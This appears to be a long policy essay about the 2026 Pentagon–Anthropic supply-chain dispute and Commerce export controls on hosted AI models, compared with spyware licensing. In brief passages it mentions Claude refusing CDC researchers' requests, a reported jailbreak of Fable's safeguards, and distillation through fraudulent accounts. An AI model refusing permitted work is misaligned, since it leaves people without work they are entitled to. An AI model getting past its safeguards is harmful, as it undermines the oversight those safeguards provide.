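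Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under one of the two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the designation under the other law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of courts managing military procurement during a war.

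The final rulings also went opposite ways, mainly because Congress had defined a supply-chain risk differently in the two laws. Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
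| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Won | Lost |

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was an adversary. In 2010 Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried about attacks on military networks through a globalised supply chain, and the department's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that openly states its terms and offers to help its customer move to a competitor, as Amodei repeatedly did, is hard to fit into that list. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over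 Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

FASCSA gave the majority more room to uphold the ban. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* treats as the ruling's central step the conclusion that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it. The majority took that word in a neutral dictionary sense, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". CCIA, a trade association that filed a brief on Anthropic's side, objects that this turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers. On the majority's reading, Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant because the law concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why.

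The majority also had to explain how Anthropic could disrupt a military operation. Michael's original memo had warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during one. By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could change Claude Gov after delivery. The majority answered that the department will need new versions, and that Anthropic trains each one. So, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports, the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage".

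The evidence for that worry was thin. The court relied partly on an episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some researchers' requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The court also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked the question to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Neither episode suggests sabotage, but a commander might still want to know in advance which requests the next version will refuse.

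Part of the concern would apply to any developer. When the D.C. Circuit heard arguments in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind. If unpredictability alone justified exclusion, the department would have to exclude OpenAI and Google too, but Anthropic stood out because it had refused a contract term.

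### The disagreement that the statutes do not explain

The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted, a question that does not depend on the wording of the two statutes. Anthropic said that officials were punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, which the First Amendment protects, and Lin agreed. She noted that the same two restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and that the first threat of a designation came after the argument reached the newspapers. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

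The D.C. Circuit majority saw an ordinary contract dispute. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the department had kept trying to do business with it. In the majority's view, the department excluded the company for refusing a term the department considered essential.

The two courts drew opposite conclusions from the continued negotiations. To the majority, they suggested that Anthropic's public criticism wasn't the problem. To Lin, they suggested that the department wasn't really afraid of Anthropic, since it wouldn't negotiate a contract with a company it suspected of sabotage. Her explanation fits the email of 4 March better, but the majority's fits the timing of the deadline, which Hegseth attached to a contract term and not to anything Anthropic had said. Officials may well have been angry about both the contract term and the criticism.

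### The dissent, and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in isolation. It comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive and subversive. Under the majority's reading, she warned, whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

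Lawyers have since applied the majority's reading to other suppliers. National Law Review points out that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying can "deny" the government its product, and so might qualify as a risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the case of a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without enough protection. No official has proposed designating either kind of firm, but both examples fit the majority's definition without stretching it, which suggests the definition is too broad.

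On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either with the same three judges or with the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that Congress's own words describe narrower threats than the dictionary does. On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

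The full court had not ruled on the rehearing petition by 20 November. Such petitions usually fail, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think that the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve this one's chances. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

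The surviving designation is much narrower than what Hegseth announced in February. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, and the FASCSA designation covers only contractors' work for the department. A shipbuilder might have to remove Claude from a navy project but could still use it for unrelated commercial work. As of mid-October, the department had not yet posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) calls that step necessary for applying the exclusion broadly.

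### May a supplier set terms for an army?

The government argues that no supplier may hold a veto over military operations. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. On this view, if an operation is lawful, officers shouldn't have to wonder whether a supplier approves of it. Michael reported that at one meeting Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if the department phoned for permission, which is close to what a commander would fear. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he worries about the uncertainty when a supplier of something critical to a mission keeps control over its lawful uses. Stratechery, which had some sympathy for Anthropic's worry about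 surveillance, also asked what standard should decide such matters if the law doesn't.

Anthropic argued that a seller may set terms and a buyer who dislikes them may go elsewhere. It had told the department about both restrictions from the beginning. It agreed that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that the restrictions came from what it knew about how its own models fail. They resemble a manufacturer's refusal to certify an engine above a certain temperature, which does not give the manufacturer control over military decisions.

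That defence suits the restriction on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Claude might be perfectly able to search through Americans' data, and Anthropic objected partly because it thinks the law allows too much. That is a political judgement about what the government should do. Companies are free to make such judgements about what they sell, but claiming to know the product best does little to justify this one.

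Both sides accept that the department could have stopped buying Claude. Lin said so, and Thayer's position implies it. They disagree about how far the department may go in stopping others from using it. The government has a fair point that ending its own contract would have left Claude inside systems that other contractors build for the military. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of examining every such use. That justifies removing Claude from military systems, but it doesn't justify the ban in Hegseth's February order on defence contractors using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

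Anthropic's argument also depends on the Pentagon being able to buy from another developer. In February it could, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If every leading developer imposed the same two restrictions, the Pentagon would have no alternative, and a few companies would in effect be setting military policy. The government's complaint about a veto would then be much harder to answer.

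The two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The California court record describes only the two restrictions. According to the record, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the others.

### What size changes

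Anthropic could afford to refuse. Nine months later, on 19 November 2026, it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange and raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* describes as the largest sum any company has raised in a listing. That is about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. Unlike NSO's lenders, Anthropic's investors were evidently not deterred. Its wealth did not help it in court, however. When Anthropic complained of damage to its reputation, the D.C. Circuit noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

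Anthropic had legal protection as well as its size. Hegseth's ban on all business with the company lasted less than a month before Lin blocked it, so nobody knows how well Anthropic would have coped with a longer one. As an American company, it could also claim constitutional rights. Lin noted that Section 3252 lacks the usual procedures for excluding a contractor, presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. NSO, an Israeli company, was in that weaker position. A foreign AI developer with as many paying customers as Anthropic might still have few constitutional claims to bring before an American judge.

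The state also has more reason to keep a company like Anthropic than it had to keep NSO, which makes blacklisting a weaker threat. The White House objected when an American firm tried to buy NSO's technology. Anthropic's models supported American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting that Freedom Bunker cites. In April, weeks after the president had said that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

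A leading developer's prominence also gives officials a reason to punish its refusal, because other suppliers pay attention when it says no. Lin concluded that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and trade associations for government contractors told her that their members feared similar treatment. So even a penalty that Anthropic can easily survive may change what smaller companies are willing to refuse.

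Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of two uses, at least under its contracts, but couldn't stop the government from looking for another developer's model to do the same work. A spyware vendor that turns down a customer has the same problem. Refusing would have been far riskier for a smaller AI company that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon, since even the narrow designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld could have put it out of business.

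## Can export licences do for AI models what they were meant to do for spyware?

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing over what the US government could do with Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest models by requiring an export licence. Governments have controlled spyware exports this way for more than a decade. A company must get permission before it sends a controlled item or technology abroad or gives it to a foreign person, and officials can refuse.

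Licensing works well under four conditions:

1. Transfers are few and separate, so an official can examine each one.
2. The official can find out in advance who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with the item.
3. The countries where suppliers are based cooperate, so a refused buyer can't simply shop elsewhere and a supplier can't escape by moving.
4. Withdrawing the licence takes away something the buyer still needs.

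Fighter jets meet all four conditions fairly well. A sale takes years to negotiate, the buyer is an air force, only a handful of countries build modern jets, and the jets eventually stop flying if the seller withholds spare parts. Spyware and AI models fail to meet different subsets of these conditions.

### How states license spyware

The main international agreement is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its 42 members agree on a list of items to control. The list isn't legally binding, but members usually write it into their own law, and firms then often need a licence to export anything on it. The members added "intrusion software" to the list in 2013, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*.

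Security researchers objected because they routinely send working exploits across borders so that software makers can fix the flaws, which on paper looks much like exporting a weapon. After a long delay, the members reworded the control and added exemptions for vulnerability research. OpenAI and Anthropic later had the same problem with their filters, which also had to permit legitimate work that looks like misuse.

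Israel isn't a member of Wassenaar, but an Israeli defence agency has to approve each government that buys from NSO. Licensing suits these sales almost as well as it suits sales of fighter jets, because there are few buyers and the agency can easily look up their records. Yet in 2021 the US blacklisted NSO over abuses by governments that should have needed Israel's approval to buy.

Much about the buyers was public, so the agency probably didn't act out of ignorance. More likely, it weighed other things besides the risk of abuse. Foreign leaders want spyware, so a government can license its sale as a favour to another government, and the licence will be only as strict as the government granting it wants.

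Even an official who cared only about abuse would have struggled to predict it. Fourteen of the EU's 27 member states have bought from NSO, and most of them would pass any ordinary check on a buyer. But a European Parliament inquiry concluded that EU governments had abused spyware and lacked the safeguards to prevent it. Greece belongs to Wassenaar and has to follow the EU's export rules, but the inquiry also found that its government had facilitated the export of Predator, a rival to Pegasus from the Intellexa consortium. The Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia reported to have committed war crimes, later abused Predator.

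### Vendors that change country

The countries where spyware suppliers are based have cooperated even less than Wassenaar's membership suggests. *Mythical Beasts*, an Atlantic Council report, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2023 and found 435 entities in 42 countries. Only 49 of these were vendors. The others were subsidiaries, holding companies, suppliers, partner firms, investors and individuals, so a regulator might need to know about eight or so other parties for each vendor. Vendors often changed their names, founders started one company after another, and money crossed borders in ways that made owners hard to trace.

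The researchers call one of these patterns jurisdiction hopping, which means setting up a subsidiary in another country to get round a restriction at home. Their example is QuaDream, an Israeli spyware vendor that set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market after export controls restricted its sales.

A company register records that a subsidiary exists but not why the firm opened it, and firms also open foreign offices to save tax or to be near customers. The researchers also describe their dataset as incomplete, so it can't show how much of the movement export controls caused. For licensing, though, whether a firm can sell through a subsidiary matters more than why it opened one. If the subsidiary can lawfully sell what its parent can't, refusing a licence in one country mainly changes which company signs the contract.

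The spyware trade survived the 2013 controls. Google attributed half of the zero-days its researchers found in 2023, and 64% of those in phones and browsers, to spyware vendors. The share might have been even higher without licensing, so these figures don't prove that the controls achieved nothing.

Withdrawing a spyware licence also takes effect slowly. A customer who already has a working exploit can keep using it until the phone maker fixes the flaw. The customer needs a new exploit only after the fix, and can use the time until then to look for another of the few vendors able to supply one.

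### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Fable 5 went on public sale, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" the company would need an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

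The order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Under the deemed export doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in California counts as sending it to that person's country. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access to the company's best models.

Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to a legal analysis from Mondaq (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which of its users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had been able to use the recalled model. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, which would make a narrower shutdown possible next time.

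A spyware vendor with a few dozen customers needs a few dozen licences. If 100 million of Fable's users were foreign, and an official could decide each case in five minutes, the decisions would take more than 4,000 officials a full year. It is also hard to define a single transfer. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export powers developed around identifiable items that pass from one party to another, while a hosted model is a service that people can use at any time from anywhere. The export might be the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the act of producing an answer, or the ability behind the answer.

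After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick and Anthropic reached a compromise that looked much more like ordinary licensing. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick told the company that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. An annex named the partners, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts more than 100 American companies and federal agencies among them. The partners' foreign employees could also use the model, as could Anthropic's. The controls remained for everyone else, and Fable 5 stayed offline for all users, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

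An official can examine a hundred named organisations. The arrangement was close to the vetted access Anthropic already ran for Mythos, except that the government now had to approve the customers. Fable could not come back this way, because Anthropic had built it for anyone who wanted to sign up.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. The company also promised to let the government test future frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

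These promises were about the product and Anthropic's procedures, and hardly about its foreign customers. A model with better safeguards is less useful to a foreign spy, so Commerce could fairly say that the risk of diversion had fallen. In practice, though, the order had worked like a product recall, and the government lifted it once Anthropic agreed to changes.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

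The recall began after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable's safeguards, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler about this report. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce responsible for export controls. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's role. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, which tests frontier models.

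An unnamed senior official was harsher, blaming the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove cites a Politico report that, before the letter, officials had asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily and Amodei had resisted.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. The company had received only verbal evidence, and it understood the technique to involve asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that the government's standard would stop essentially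 all new frontier releases if it applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing of frontier models.

Anthropic's account is the more detailed of the two and had some outside support. A group of cybersecurity experts asked the government to reverse the order, and a researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. But Anthropic had reason to play the episode down, and the government never published its evidence. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. An export control would be a more natural response to that fear than to a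 jailbreak, because the concern would be who was using the model.

The two sides also seem to disagree about what should trigger a control. Anthropic's defence assumes what Hoefer calls an incremental-risk approach, in which officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do materially more than other available models already allow. Under a capability-based approach, officials can control a model because it has a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, because officials don't have to know what every other model can do.

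The choice hardly matters for Pegasus, since the sensitive ability is the whole product. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so for AI the choice determines how much of the industry needs a licence. When Hoefer wrote, three days after the letter, the government had published no standard connecting a test result to a restriction.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

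Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick claimed. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transfers if it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

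BIS makes the second kind of demand in an "is-informed" letter. It sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review.

Commerce had not previously treated a model itself as the controlled item, though BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, had controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule. Calling the model "technology" is also awkward, because the statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify the controlled item.

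Treating hosted access as an export was a larger departure. When someone in Toronto uses Fable, the weights stay in the United States, and only a question and an answer cross the border. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they don't receive the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

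The old view is hard to defend as policy for a model like Mythos, because a foreign intelligence service that can get working exploits from it over the internet has little need for the weights. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, but it doesn't settle whether Commerce could act under the existing law.

The order's worldwide scope was also new. The military-intelligence power concerns specific countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreign person everywhere. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they know of no precedent for a restriction this broad. The order cut off close allies, many of whom were relying on Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026)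 quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who called this "baffling" from an administration that was willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent six days after the order, said it appeared to be "a significant new application" of export powers.

Unlike in the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued, among other things, that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

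Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers warning that companies building on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The case ended without a ruling on whether hosted access is an export, so Commerce can still claim that it is.

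### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out compulsory licensing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the developers. After classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, the director of the National Security Agency would decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with officials.

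Section 3(c) of the order adds that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. The letter to Anthropic did not technically breach this, because Lutnick relied on export law. But the distinction may not have meant much to a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

OpenAI was the next developer to come under this nominally voluntary arrangement. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a short-term step towards wider availability and, according to Axios, said such reviews were not sustainable. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

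Spyware vendors know before a sale that they need permission, while an AI developer knows only that it might, and not which abilities or test results would lead to a letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone. A letter is faster, and officials who think a model already on sale is dangerous can't wait a year for a rule, but they should still write one afterwards.

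Kessler told the committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but the major AI export rule that came out in November was about chips. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November, and according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) it took effect four days later, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign operators that already have the chips also need a licence before they start serving such customers on that scale, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule also formally repealed the unenforced 2025 framework, including its control on model weights.

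BIS once advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule departs from this advice even though the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. Commerce is still claiming authority over remote access, but it does so in a published rule about hardware. Licensing fits hardware better because servers have to be physically shipped.

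### Chinese buyers in Singapore

In July, between those two actions, the Atlantic Council argued that AI controls built around named countries and companies were failing just as spyware controls had. Its main evidence was a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military. The sales were apparently legal, because that list restricts what the Pentagon itself may buy and export law did not extend AI restrictions to subsidiaries.

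With no common rule, each developer had set its own restrictions, so a buyer refused by one could try the others. Google allowed customers in Singapore and Hong Kong but banned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. OpenAI kept out of Hong Kong and served some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thought it could enforce its terms. Anthropic restricted access in mainland China and Hong Kong, and reportedly acted against Chinese companies that were distilling its models through Singapore subsidiaries.

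Distillation doesn't even require a subsidiary. Anthropic told the Senate banking committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 1,160 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so no single account has to look unusual. This is one company's accusation against a competitor, though OpenAI also suspended Alibaba-affiliated developers in June because it suspected distillation. In July the US Treasury Secretary announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, after speculation that China's Moonshot AI had used American companies' work to train its Kimi K3 model.

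The Atlantic Council makes four proposals, all of them adapted from its work on spyware:

- **Regulate the whole market.** Resellers and business customers would have to disclose who ultimately owns them. Commerce could start by expanding its Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions on a listed company to firms that it owns at least half of.
- **Track people as well as companies.** Officials would follow the officers and owners of restricted firms, so that a new company name wouldn't give them a clean record.
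- **Screen investment.** Treasury's checks on American money going abroad, which mostly concern semiconductors, would also cover offensive AI.
- **Act with allies.** Limits on three American developers achieve little if Chinese developers can fill the gap from outside US jurisdiction.

The comparison with QuaDream is weaker than the Atlantic Council suggests. QuaDream was trying to escape the state that licensed it, whereas the sellers in the Singapore cases stayed in the United States and the buyers came to them through subsidiaries. That problem is easier to fix. Washington can stop sales to Alibaba's subsidiary just by telling OpenAI and Google to find out who owns their business customers, while Israel would probably have needed another government's help to stop QuaDream's subsidiary. A frontier developer would also find it harder to escape its government than a spyware firm with a few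 hundred staff would, because it depends on huge data centres full of chips that the US government controls.

Ownership disclosure is therefore a better idea for AI than it was for spyware. The November rule already applies part of this idea to chips. It counts a data centre's customers by where their ultimate parent is based, and if the data centre won't provide enough information about them, officials presume that the exporter knew of a violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule can cover a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but provides AI models to a Chinese company. But the rule covers only hardware that is abroad or on its way there. If OpenAI serves a Singapore subsidiary from a data centre in Texas, no chip has left the country, so the sale seems to fall outside the rule.

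The middle two proposals carry over less well. The same few founders and investors keep reappearing in the spyware trade, so it makes sense to track them, and doing so might also help identify a subsidiary's real owners. But 25,000 fraudulent accounts have no directors to track and no owner who would disclose their identity honestly. Screening investment affects who can afford to build a model but doesn't control who can log in to one. Developers are more likely to catch distillation by looking for patterns across accounts.

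Cooperation with allies matters most for preventing certain actors from getting chips and model weights. It does much less to limit the supply of models from China, which has strong developers of its own and, like Israel, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### What a government can switch off

Access to hosted AI is far easier to revoke than access to spyware. Anthropic's shutdown took Fable and Mythos away from every customer at once, while a government that had bought an exploit could have kept using it. Developers can also cut off a single customer if they know which one. A licensing system for hosted models could therefore admit customers fairly freely, provided that somebody monitored what they did and quickly removed those who misused the models.

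Revocation, however, ends only future use. A customer who has already used Mythos to find a flaw in a popular router still knows about the flaw. Whoever collected 29 million of Claude's answers still has them after the accounts close. Distillation is so damaging to licensing because a model trained on such answers keeps the abilities it gained even after the developer withdraws access.

A government that cuts off foreign access to AI models also gives customers a reason to avoid them. Mondaq's analysis raises the question of whether businesses outside the United States should rely on American AI that may suddenly become unavailable. Shalev Hulio, the NSO co-founder who now sells AI to governments, makes the same point in his sales pitch. The obvious alternative for a worried customer is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run.

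Once a developer publishes a model's weights, export licences can no longer control who gets them. Anyone can download them, so there is no buyer to check and no list of who has a copy, and withdrawing permission later has no effect on the copies. Spyware customers need new exploits as phone makers fix old flaws, but a downloaded model keeps running without its developer's help. A government can only stop the developer from publishing, and only if it has authority over that developer and is willing to use it. The 2025 US framework covered only weights that developers kept private, so it did not restrict publication.

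Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. If the suspicions about its training are correct, abilities that began in a hosted American model are now in files that nobody can withdraw. An American licence requirement could have prevented this only while Moonshot was still collecting the American model's outputs.

A licence can then achieve at most a delay, whose length depends on how far open models are behind the best hosted ones. Anthropic forecast that others would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which suggests the delay would be short. Even a short delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, because attackers who later get a comparable model can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed. But defenders need the model during those months. The letter of 12 June ended their access along with everyone else's, and the letter of 26 June restored it only for a selected group of American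 organisations.

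## Can a state hide behind an AI developer?

Export officials want to know who is using a dangerous tool and what for, but some states buy tools from private firms partly to hide this. Plausible deniability is a state's ability to benefit from an act while credibly denying that it ordered or knew of it. Critics of military contractors and spyware vendors often complain that these firms sell deniability along with the service.

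A state's denial of involvement can rest on three things: a person or company legally separate from the state carries out the act or supplies the means, the evidence left behind doesn't point to the state, and the seller, who might know the truth, keeps quiet or cannot find it out. A denial can survive without one of these, but it is easier to challenge.

### How Russia denied Wagner

Wagner's value as cover for the Russian state depended mostly on appearing separate from it. Russian law made no provision for private military companies, so the group didn't officially exist, and the Kremlin could treat its fighters as private citizens abroad. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who ran Wagner, denied any connection to it until September 2022 and sued people who reported one. In January 2020, President Vladimir Putin said that any Russians fighting in Libya neither represented the Russian state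 nor received money from it.

These denials were useful even to people who didn't believe them. In February 2018 a force that included Wagner fighters attacked a position in eastern Syria where American soldiers were working with local allies. Russian commanders told the Americans that the attackers weren't theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers, and neither government had to treat the battle as a clash between Russia and the United States.

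Russia dropped the denial only after Prigozhin's mutiny in June 2023, although journalists had reported links between Wagner and the state for years. A few days after the mutiny, Putin said that the state had fully financed Wagner, and that pay and bonuses alone had cost about 86 billion roubles (roughly $1 billion) in a year. He presumably admitted this because he now wanted Wagner's fighters to remember who had been paying them.

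Even then, Russia could still dispute its legal responsibility for particular crimes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this alone did not make it responsible for their abuses. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened.

AI developers don't offer this kind of separation. Wagner's own men did the fighting, whereas a developer normally supplies a tool and the customer decides how to use it. In that respect the developer is closer to a spyware vendor.

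### What spyware vendors can see

A government agency usually runs a spyware operation itself, so its denial depends on a lack of evidence and the vendor's silence. According to *Cyber Mercenaries*, spyware leaves no digital trace of the specific intruder. Intellexa's Predator sends stolen data through a chain of relay servers before it reaches a server in the customer's country, so an investigator who finds the first relay still doesn't know where the chain ends.

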